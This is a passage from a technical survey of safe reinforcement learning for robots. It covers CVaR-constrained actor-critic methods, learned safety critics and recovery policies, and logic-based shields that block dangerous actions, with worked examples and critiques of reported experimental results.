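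The model-free version is a form of Q-learning that keeps a table with a value for each state, threshold and action. Once the agent observes the cost, the change in *b* is known, so a single real step can update the table for every threshold on the grid. One training run therefore covers all values of α, and the user picks the matching starting threshold afterwards. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand's impossibility result, which applies to policies that track the risk level.

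Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid map with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for each crater, where the robot sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They used about 5,000 threshold values and ten random seeds. For small α, the learned policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell because it took a longer route. Q-learning closely matched a version that knew the map's probabilities, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes.

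Muni and colleagues have tested the operator only with tables, though they expect it to work with neural networks as well. Their convergence proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that lead into craters.

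## Training a policy under a limit on tail risk

A robot that senses its surroundings by lidar has too many states for the tables that Muni and colleagues used. Methods that train neural networks usually leave out the remaining threshold and accept an approximation. They estimate the CVaR of the cost, compare it with a budget and adjust the policy. These methods differ mainly in how they estimate the tail and constrain the policy.

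### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is a common baseline for later methods. Yang and co-workers published a version with a Gaussian cost critic in 2021 and one with a quantile critic in 2023. Both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that uses a replay buffer and pays the policy a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its actions varied. One round of training in the quantile version goes as follows:

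1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each transition, including the cost, in the replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of stored transitions.

2. It moves the reward critic towards the target
$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q_R(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a'|s')\big),$$
where *a*′ is a fresh action from the current policy and β is the weight of the entropy bonus. The agent keeps two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

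3. It draws random quantile levels τ and τ′, computes the error
$$u = c + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a') - Z_\tau(s,a),$$
and updates the cost critic *Z* with the quantile loss ρ_τ(*u*).

4. It estimates the CVaR of the future cost by averaging *M* quantiles from the tail:
$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} Z_{\tau_k}(s,a), \qquad \tau_k \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[1-\alpha,\,1].$$

5. It changes the policy so as to reduce
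$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a|s) - Q_R(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\big].$$

6. It updates the multiplier, in effect by
$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K\,(\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)] - \bar d\,)\big),$$
where $\bar d$ is the discounted budget. A similar update raises β when the policy's entropy falls below a set minimum.

With α = 1, Γ is the mean and the agent is risk-neutral.

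Suppose the robot's reward critic gives 10 for route A, which is shorter, and 9 for route B. A risk-neutral agent uses the mean costs of 2 and 3, so it prefers A whatever the multiplier λ is. With α = 0.1, the agent uses CVaR costs of 20 and 3 instead. Route A scores 10 − 20λ and route B scores 9 − 3λ, so the agent prefers B once λ exceeds about 0.06. As long as the robot takes A, its CVaR exceeds the budget of 5 by 15, and λ soon rises above that value.

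The critic estimates discounted costs, so Yang converts the episode budget with

$$\bar d = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

where *T* is the episode length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion assumes that costs arrive evenly over the episode.

Adjusting λ according to the average of Γ over all states in the batch is a more serious approximation. Yang defines a safe policy as one that meets the limit in every state, but a single multiplier cannot enforce that. Suppose one starting position in ten always leads to a cost of 40 and the other nine cost nothing. The average of the ten CVaRs is 4, which is within a budget of 5, so λ falls even though the worst 10% of episodes cost 40 each. The policy update also ranks actions by the CVaR of the cost still to come, the flawed shortcut that Lim and Malik analysed. Yang reports that the method works well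 in practice but acknowledges that it has no convergence proof.

For the quantile version, the thesis's pseudocode draws the levels in step 4 from [α, 1] instead of [1 − α, 1]. The two ranges coincide at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.1 the pseudocode would average the worst 90% of outcomes rather than the worst 10%.

### WCSAC's results from 2021 and 2023

The 2021 results are now historical, but they still show most clearly what a tail constraint changes. The experiment used the Gaussian critic, three seeds and a navigation task with one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a cost budget of 15. SAC with an ordinary multiplier met the budget in testing, with a mean cost of 14.3, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 142. If costs cannot be negative, the highest possible average for those episodes is 143, so nearly all of the cost fell in them. SAC without any constraint averaged only 57 in its worst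 10%.

WCSAC with α = 0.1 reduced the average cost in the worst 10% to 14.3, just within the budget. Its return was −0.43, against 0.97 for unconstrained SAC and 0.27 for SAC with the ordinary multiplier. These results come from only three seeds, so chance could have affected them a lot. At α = 0.9 the Gaussian formula adds only about a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, yet this almost risk-neutral agent had a mean cost of 4.2, less than a third of 14.3.

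Yang then used a toy problem to test how the shape of the cost distribution matters. A spy goes on 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take on each. Riskier missions bring more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. The total cost over 100 missions is close to Gaussian, and both critics kept the CVaR within the limit at every α. In another version, the agency retires a spy who has brought in too little information after five missions, which splits the total costs into two clusters. The quantile critic still met the limit at every α. The Gaussian critic met it only when α was about 0.7 or higher. Below that, it became less safe as α fell, even though a lower α is meant to make the agent more cautious.

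The larger experiment used Safety Gym with ten seeds and a budget of 25. The robot had to reach goals in PointGoal and press buttons among moving obstacles in CarButton. Each cell below gives the reward, the mean cost, and the mean cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Agent | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
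| WCSAC, Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| WCSAC, quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| WCSAC, quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the quantile versions met their own limits on both tasks. The Gaussian assumption about the tail cannot explain all of the difference, because at α = 1 the Gaussian formula reduces to the mean, and the agent trained that way still had a mean cost of 40 on PointGoal. Yang observed that this agent's multiplier quickly settled at a small value, as if the policy were already safe, which suggests that the critic underestimated even the mean. The quantile critic seems to have learned better in general, but each gradient step took about twice as much computing time.

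On CarButton, the agents that met the limit did almost nothing useful. PPO with an ordinary multiplier nearly matched the risk-neutral quantile agent on both tasks, so the evidence for the quantile critic is strongest when it is compared with other SAC-based agents.

### Estimating the tail from whole episodes

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization (CPPO), an extension of PPO, which limits how far one update can change the policy. CPPO runs a batch of complete episodes and computes the CVaR from their totals, so it doesn't need a distributional critic.

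CPPO constrains the return instead of a separate cost. The mean return of the worst share α of episodes has to stay above a floor *f*. With *D* for the return of an episode and *t* for the trial threshold in the sampling formula, the algorithm minimises

$$L = -J_R(\pi) + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t-D,\,0)\big] - t + f\Big)$$

over the policy and *t*, while λ rises whenever the bracket is positive. The resulting update makes the actions of an episode more or less likely in proportion to

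$$D - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(t-D,\,0).$$

For example, if α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and *t* = 100, an episode with a return of 120 has weight 120. An episode with a return of 60 falls 40 short of *t*, so its weight is 60 − 5 × 40 = −140, and the update lowers the probability of every action the agent took in it.

Because the estimate uses whole episodes, it avoids WCSAC's averaging over states. For a robot with one bad starting position in ten, the tail would include the full 40. But the CVaR term penalises every action in a bad episode, including those that didn't contribute to the bad outcome, whereas a critic can attribute the cost to particular steps.

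The floor also changes during training. Ying and colleagues set it to the mean return of the worst *K* of *N* episodes in the previous round, with *K*/*N* larger than α. If α is 0.1 and *K*/*N* is 0.2, the worst tenth of episodes must do as well on average as the worst fifth did a round earlier. This steers training toward steady improvement in the worst episodes, but a regulator could not set this floor in advance.

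The 2022 experiments covered five walking, hopping and swimming tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten seeds. On the one-legged Hopper, CPPO reached a reward of 3,145 with a standard deviation of 158, while ordinary PPO reached 2,726 with a standard deviation of 886. On Swimmer, CPPO reached 183 and PPO reached 122. CPPO's lead on the other three tasks was smaller than the standard deviations. It also did well on Hopper and Swimmer after Ying and colleagues changed the robot's mass or added noise to its observations. They did not measure safety separately from reward, so the results are evidence of steadier performance but not of fewer unsafe events.

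### Bounding each change of policy

WCSAC and CPPO use a multiplier, λ, that accumulates past excesses over the limit. If an agent badly breaks its limit early on, λ can grow so large that the agent's best option is to stay still. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, blame this mechanism for overly conservative WCSAC policies and use no multiplier. At each update, their algorithm searches the trust region, the set of policies close to the current one, for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted CVaR within the limit.

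The prediction has to come from existing data, because the new policy π′ has not yet acted. For the mean cost it is

$$\hat J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_C(s,a)\Big],$$

where μ is the policy that collected the replay data. The advantage *A*_C is the extra cost of an action compared with the current policy's average in that state. If π′ takes an action twice as often as μ did, the action's extra cost counts double. An analogous formula predicts the mean of the squared cost. The two together give the variance, and the Gaussian formula turns the mean and variance into a CVaR.

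Kim and Oh prove that the true CVaR exceeds this prediction by at most a constant times *D*(μ, π′)*D*(π, π′), where *D* measures how differently two policies act. The bound assumes Gaussian costs, so it does not cover distributions like that of route A. The running algorithm also omits the bound's correction term, which would allow only tiny updates. It limits the size of the step instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') \le \delta - \delta_{\mathrm{old}}.$$

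Here *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between policies, and δ is 0.001. The value of δ_old grows as the current policy moves away from the replay data, so an agent takes smaller steps when its data are out of date. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the update leaves out reward and only reduces the predicted CVaR.

The 2022 experiments used five seeds and α = 0.125 on two MuJoCo tasks, three Safety Gym tasks and a simulated Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm at α = 1, since only the risk level differs. The two settings had similar scores, but α = 0.125 produced fewer total violations on three of the five MuJoCo and Safety Gym tasks. Violation totals were similar on the other two, which used a two-legged walker and the four-legged Doggo.

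WCSAC and CPPO both learned to stand still in the Jackal simulation, so Kim and Oh left them out of the test on the real robot. Kim and Oh's agent drove ten real episodes among obstacles without a violation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an agent with a 20% chance of a violation in each episode would still complete ten without one about 11% of the time. Kim and Oh cite the 2021 WCSAC paper, so their results don't show whether the quantile version would also have learned to stand still.

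### Too few samples in the tail

The estimated CVaR is noisy because few recorded episodes fall in the tail. After 100 crossings by route A, the standard error is about 0.9 for the estimated mean cost but roughly 9 for the estimated CVaR of the worst 10%, larger than the budget of 5. Reducing that error to 0.9 would take about 10,000 crossings. As a policy becomes safer, it also produces fewer disasters to learn from.

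Keswani and colleagues express the same problem for a quantile critic. If δ now stands for the root-mean-square error of the estimated quantiles, the error in the CVaR is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

That is 3.2 times δ for the worst 10% of outcomes and 10 times δ for the worst 1%. The bound helps only if δ is small, and an agent has the least data on the tail quantiles.

Part of the scarcity comes from the hard cut-off in CVaR, since an episode on the good side of the threshold adds nothing to the estimate of the tail. Optimised certainty equivalents are a wider family of risk measures that keep the trial threshold but let the designer choose the penalty *u*:

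$$\min_t \big\{ t + \mathbb{E}[u(C-t)] \big\}.$$

Setting *u*(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)/α gives the sampling formula for CVaR, and setting *u*(*x*) = (e^{kx} − 1)/*k* gives entropic risk. Another penalty, which weights each unit of cost above the threshold by 5.5 and each unit below it by 0.5, gives an equal mixture of the mean and the CVaR of the worst 10%, and every episode contributes to it.

A training loop like Ying and colleagues' would need little change to use such a penalty, because it already adjusts *t* alongside the policy. The designer would have to reset the budget, though. Route A scores 11 under the mixture and 20 under the CVaR, so keeping the CVaR budget would permit more tail risk.

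### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, which Keswani and colleagues published as a preprint in February 2026, keeps WCSAC's policy objective and quantile critic but takes the multiplier's signal from elsewhere. It records the total costs of recent episodes in a window *W* and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W] - d)\big).$$

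With this update, a critic that underestimates cost can no longer keep λ low, as the Gaussian critic apparently did on PointGoal. The update also detects the bad starting position that WCSAC's average hides. Tail data is still scarce, however, and the policy still relies on the critic to decide which actions to avoid.

The other main change is to the reward critics. Ordinary training can settle on weights that fit the data so far but generalise poorly. Keswani and colleagues train several pairs of reward critics and add random noise to every weight update, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The noise helps the critics escape poor solutions and keeps them different from one another. To compute the training target, they take the lower estimate from each pair and average these across the pairs. They don't add noise to the cost critic's updates because doing so made the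 quantiles unstable and led to constraint violations.

They report the lowest cost on 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and costs 19% to 63% lower than the baselines' on tasks with a speed limit. On the four-legged Ant task, with a cost limit of 25, the agent earned a reward of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, while WCSAC earned 2,846 at a cost of 10.6. On HalfCheetah, both had zero cost and almost the same reward.

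WCSAC was already well within the budget on both tasks, so the higher reward on Ant matters more than the lower cost. The costs are also averaged over episodes, and a method can lower its average cost without reducing its tail risk.

### When pessimism stops exploration

The agents that froze in Kim and Oh's tests illustrate another drawback of caution. An agent that overestimates the cost of an action stops trying it, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small maze with two paths to the goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there. The long path always has a cost of 4. The budget is 5 and α is 0.05.

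When the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, so a risk-neutral agent may take it. The path's CVaR is 20, so a cautious agent can take only the long path. Over ten seeds, WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared only 10% of the time. In the remaining runs, it could get stuck and take neither path.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) trains the same risk-averse policy as WCSAC but collects data with a more exploratory one. It uses the disagreement among several critics to measure uncertainty. It adds a multiple of this disagreement to the average estimate of reward and subtracts a multiple from the average estimate of each cost quantile.

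Suppose two cost critics estimate the tail cost of the long path at 4 and 8. Their average is 6, which is over the budget of 5, so a WCSAC agent that relied on the average would treat the path as unsafe. The standard deviation is 2. With the factor of 2 that McCarthy and colleagues use in the maze, the optimistic estimate is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, which is within the budget. If the agent tries the path, training corrects both estimates to the actual cost of 4.

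ORAC then shifts the average action of the policy in the direction that increases

$$\hat Q_R(s,a) - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_{C,\alpha}(s,a), \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\;\lambda - (d - \hat Q_{C,\alpha}(s,a))\big),$$

where the hats mark the optimistic estimates. If λ is 4 and the optimistic tail cost is 2, the weight on cost falls to 4 − (5 − 2) = 1. When the optimistic cost exceeds the budget, the weight rises above λ instead. The algorithm limits the size of the shift and reduces it to zero over the course of training.

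ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight of ten with the 10% guard. McCarthy and colleagues had added a small bonus in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long path, so ORAC, the optimistic agent, had some help finding it.

The gains were smaller on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds and a cost budget of 10. On PointGoal1 with α = 0.5, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 and WCSAC 33.8, with almost equal tail costs. On PointButton1 with α = 0.5, ORAC met the limit with a tail cost of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it at 11.9. With α = 0.25, neither agent met the limit. ORAC earned a higher reward than WCSAC, 11.2 against 10.1, but had a higher tail cost, 12.7 against 11.4. McCarthy and colleagues call the gain in reward significant, but the standard deviation of each agent's reward was about three times the difference.

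### The reward that a strict α costs

Optimism cannot recover reward that only risky policies earn. A smaller α rules out more policies, and the best of those that remain may earn much less. On PointGoal, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced the quantile WCSAC's reward from 15.5 to 9.2, while the mean cost of the worst half of episodes fell only from 28.7 to 22.6.

McCarthy and colleagues recently tested agents in CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The agent has to keep a building comfortable and limit its demand on the grid, and it should store electricity for rare power cuts. The budget for tail cost was 720, and α was 0.05. The risk-neutral agent had a reward of −606 and a tail cost of 861. WCSAC reduced the tail cost to 700, but its reward fell to −1,418. ORAC also stayed within the budget, with a tail cost of 703, and its reward of −1,299 recovered about 15% of what WCSAC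 had lost.

Part of that loss may be unnecessary, because both cautious agents ended about 20 below the budget and an agent that used up the margin might earn more reward. The constraint itself causes the rest, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm the rare events do. A designer can train at several values of α and compare the results, though each value requires its own training run.

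### Violations during training

All of these methods aim to meet the limit at the end of training. In Kim and Oh's tests on the goal-reaching task, the final policy broke the safety rule in 0.07% of steps, or less than once per 1,000-step episode. During training, the agent broke it about 45,000 times on average. Larger batches of replay data reduced the total to about 28,000, and smaller ones raised it to about 85,000.

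The multiplier methods react to harm only after it occurs, and a smaller α changes little at the start, before the critic has learned the costs. The trust region limits how quickly the policy can get worse, but also how quickly an unsafe initial policy can improve.

Yang et al. and McCarthy et al. both state that their methods do not guarantee safe training. ORAC raises a specific concern because it uses a low estimate of an action's cost where its cost critics disagree, which is where the agent's estimates are least certain. Even so, ORAC incurred lower costs than WCSAC early in training on PointGoal1. That task assigns the same small cost to every mistake, so an agent can learn by trial and error, which a machine that a single collision would destroy could not do.

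## Blocking dangerous actions with learned predictors and expert rules

If a single collision would destroy a robot, it needs protection before its critic has learned anything from collisions. One way to protect it is to let the policy propose any action but send only those that pass a check to the motors.

### From proposal to execution

Most of these systems repeat the same loop at every step:

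1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The check scores the proposal. The score may be a plain yes or no, or an estimated probability of harm that the system compares with a threshold.
3. If the action passes, the robot executes it.
4. If the action fails, the system either draws another one from the policy or substitutes one from a fallback policy.
5. The learner stores the result and updates the policy.

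When the robot chooses from a short list of actions, the check can remove the unsafe ones before the policy chooses. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines the resulting policy with a function *S*(*s*, *a*), which is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one:

$$\pi_S(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,S(s,a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,S(s,a').$$

Suppose the policy gives driving forward a probability of 0.6, turning left 0.3 and turning right 0.1. If the check blocks driving forward, the probabilities of turning left and right become 0.75 and 0.25. If it blocks all three actions, *Z* is 0 and a default policy takes over.

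A check can raise a false alarm and block a safe action, which reduces reward, or it can miss a danger and let a harmful action through. The check may be a learned predictor, a set of rules written by an expert, a person who watches the robot, or a combination of checks, as in the blended shields of the RAIL method.

### A critic that predicts failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use a safety critic as the check. Let *c* be 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The critic learns from single steps, with the target

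$$Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\mathrm{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

The episode ends at the first failure, so without discounting, this value is the probability that the agent will ever fail. Suppose γ_risk is 0.9 and driving forward puts the robot on a patch half the time and out of danger otherwise. The action's score is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so a threshold of 0.2 would block it.

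The method called safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL) starts with pre-training where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. There the agent learns an easier task, and the critic learns from the agent's failures. The agent then learns the real task. At each step it samples several actions, discards those that the critic scores above the threshold, and picks among the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If every sample is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score.

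The choice of pre-training data matters because a critic predicts failure under whatever behaviour follows an action. If the data include episodes from a poor early policy, the critic rates a careful step near a patch as dangerous because that policy often moved onto the patch afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the safety critic on a small buffer of recent episodes in which the check was already filtering actions. During pre-training, they also prefer actions that score just below the threshold, where another observation is most informative.

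A simulated four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second, then learned to run at 0.4. With SQRL, it fell in about 5% of attempts during this learning. With ordinary SAC and the same practice, it fell about three times as often. A robotic hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but performed the task better with SAC. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 the agent walked around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

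Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the threshold, under assumptions that they do not impose in the experiments. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover every state and action that comes up later, and every safe state must have a safe action. The probability of any transition into an unsafe state must be either zero or above the threshold. Route A from the earlier examples, with its 5% chance of disaster, would break this condition at a threshold of 0.1.

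### A second policy for getting out of trouble

SQRL trains one policy to do the task and stay safe, while *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses a separate policy for each. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety. If the safety critic's risk estimate for its proposed action is above the threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimise that estimate chooses the action instead. The task policy regains control once its proposed actions are no longer above the threshold.

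Both the safety critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at various points and used a simple scripted controller to steer it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm must lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to its movements. A script that demonstrates failure serves as the expert here, so the recordings need not show the task done well. The critic and the recovery policy then continue to learn from the agent's own experience.

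The block-lifting experiments used 20,000 recorded transitions for pre-training, though 1,000 also gave good results. Performance was much worse without pre-training. It fell much less when the safety critic and recovery policy were pre-trained but then stopped learning, so most of the protection came from the recorded data.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its successes plus one, divided by its violations plus one. Across six simulated tasks with ten seeds, they report that Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot with three seeds, it scored about three times higher. The score counts only violations during online training, not those in the recordings, although the competing methods with a safety critic had the same recordings. A method with 99 successes and nine violations also gets the same score as one with nine successes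 and no violations.

On most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The check had detected the danger, but either too late or when there was no good way to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the system could call a human supervisor when it detects danger, if there is still time for the person to act.

### Contrastive risk prediction

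Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier instead of a safety critic. An ordinary classifier would need examples of actions that never lead to harm, and nobody can be sure of that label. Their classifier compares state-action pairs from unsafe episodes with pairs from all episodes, so it needs no safe examples. If *F* is its output, the probability of harm is

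$$p = \frac{F}{1-F}.$$

Suppose the robot has driven forward from the doorway ten times, and six of those episodes ended on a patch. The ideal output is *F* = 6/(6 + 10) = 0.375, which gives *p* = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6.

The conversion works only if training weights unsafe pairs by their actual share of all pairs. If 5% of pairs come from unsafe episodes but the two groups get equal weight, *p* comes out 20 times too high, up to its cap of 1. Many harmless actions would then be flagged as dangerous.

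The agent subtracts a multiple of *p* from the reward and ends the episode when the next action's *p* exceeds 0.9. Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises linearly over an unsafe episode, so one that starts at zero risk and would fail after 100 steps ends at step 90. Ending an episode is easy in a simulator, but a real car moving at speed would still need a way to stop safely.

They use the same assumption to derive how large the penalty must be for the best unsafe episode to score below the worst safe one. In this 100-step case with γ = 0.99, the multiple of *p* must exceed about 18 times the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. This partly answers Ray and colleagues' objection that nobody can calculate a suitable penalty beforehand, but real risk rarely rises as evenly as they assume.

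The classifier starts with no recorded violations, so the agent has to fail a few times first. On four MuJoCo tasks with three seeds, Zhang and Guo's method traded reward against violations about as well as a model-based competitor. It did better on Hopper and Humanoid and slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah, where it needed more unsafe examples at the start. It also clearly beat two methods with an adjustable penalty.

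### How learned checks go wrong

A false alarm tends to last, because the robot never tries the blocked action again. A stricter threshold produces more false alarms. In a game-like test in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the strictest shield kept the agent from eating apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* warns that a wrongly blocked action may even be the best one available.

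Discounting can make the check miss a distant danger. With γ_risk = 0.9, a certain crash 20 steps ahead scores 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, which is below a threshold of 0.2. The alarm comes only when the crash is 15 steps away, which is too late if the robot needs 18 steps to stop. Raising γ_risk gives earlier warning, but the critic then has to predict further ahead, where its errors are larger.

Even a fairly accurate check can let through many dangerous actions when most proposed actions are dangerous. Suppose the robot samples 100 actions in a difficult position and 90 of them are dangerous. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and passes all the safe ones leaves nine dangerous actions and ten safe ones. If the dangerous ones have higher predicted reward, the policy will probably favour them.

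The safety critic makes further errors in new surroundings, where it must estimate the risk of states unlike any in its data. In the SQRL algorithm as Srinivasan and colleagues list it, the second phase does not update the critic, so these errors stay uncorrected.

### Shields from written specifications

If an expert can state the rules and say how the environment may behave, the check for dangerous actions doesn't have to be learned. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In their notation, G means "always" and X means "at the next step".

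Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, although nobody has told it how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. One part of the specification reads

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

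In words, if the valve is open now and closes at the next step, it stays closed for two steps after that.

The expert also supplies an abstraction, a coarse description of everything the environment might do. Here it states that 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, none while it is closed, and that 0 to 1 litre flows out. A program then builds the shield as follows:

1. It combines the specification and the abstraction into a game with 602 states. The agent chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses any water level that the abstraction allows.
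2. It finds the winning states, from which the agent can obey the rules forever whatever the environment does.
3. It blocks every action that could lead out of the winning states.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the water level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would raise the level by 6 litres to 99. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. A one-second lookahead would miss both limits.

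Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish a preemptive shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions, from a post-posed shield, which corrects the agent's choice afterwards. Both can protect the tank from the first step of training, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. To interfere as little as possible, the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a rule violation in some environment that fits the abstraction, however unlikely that environment is.

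This guarantee depends on the abstraction being accurate. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. In the game, any departure from the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

The benefit may also not appear in the average reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) extends shielding to agents whose sensors do not reveal the full state. In one of its tasks, Evade, the shield improved the reward only marginally. Some of the moves it blocked had a very low probability of collision, so the unshielded agent rarely suffered for taking them. Such a shield is hardly worth having if a collision is only a small setback, but average reward is a poor way to judge it if a collision is catastrophic.

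### A minimum time to collision

Some rules need no logic program. An engineer might have a car brake whenever

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap to the vehicle ahead}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

falls below two seconds. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time is three seconds and the agent's action passes. At 15 metres it is 1.5 seconds, and the rule replaces the action with braking.

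The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second, 10 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the rule allows the agent to continue. The front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rule triggers about 0.55 seconds later, by which time the rear car has covered 11 metres at full speed. Even if the rear car then brakes instantly and equally hard, it needs the same distance to stop as the front car did, so the 10-metre gap is a metre too short. A second rule setting a minimum gap would help, but it would have to assume how hard the car ahead can brake.

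Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, combine a learned collision predictor with a hand-written avoidance policy. An agent practises near a moving obstacle on a small grid and records which states led to a collision within two steps. A classifier learns to recognise such states from the distance between the agent and the obstacle and their directions of travel. When the classifier predicts a collision on a new grid, the avoidance policy moves the agent out of the obstacle's path and makes it wait.

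With Q-learning in the practice phase, the best classifier was right 92% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.83. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of dangers detected. These figures imply about eight errors for every 20 dangers the classifier recognised. If half the errors were missed dangers, it missed roughly one danger in six. Entezami and colleagues still report significantly fewer violations on three new grids than with ordinary random exploration. The classifier transfers only to places where the obstacle moves similarly.

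### Models inside the shield

A model-free learner can have a shield that uses a model. The tank's agent learns its policy from recorded transitions alone, but the abstraction specifies which water levels can follow each action. The time-to-collision formula is also a model, since it predicts future positions from present speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* describes its system as model-based shielding combined with data-driven learning.

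Recovery RL has a model-free version, which trains the recovery policy directly against the safety critic, and a model-based version, which learns to predict the next state and plans with those predictions. Both did well at navigation, but only the model-based version clearly beat earlier methods in the block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the safety critic. These results therefore do not support a general claim about model-free recovery.

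SQRL trains its critic without predicting states, although someone may have to build the simulator it practises in. The agent remains model-free because it never plans with that simulator. Comparisons between shielded and unshielded agents should still consider what knowledge went into the shield, because part of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than the learning method.

### ProSh: a shield for expected cost

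The checks above accept or reject single actions, whereas a budget on expected cost can allow a risky action some of the time. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give a small example with a budget of 0.5, in which the best policy picks each of two actions with equal probability. A classic shield forbids the costly action. Sootla and colleagues' method also forbids it, because one path through it has a cost above 0.5. Probabilistic Shielding via Risk Augmentation (ProSh) instead limits how often the agent takes it.

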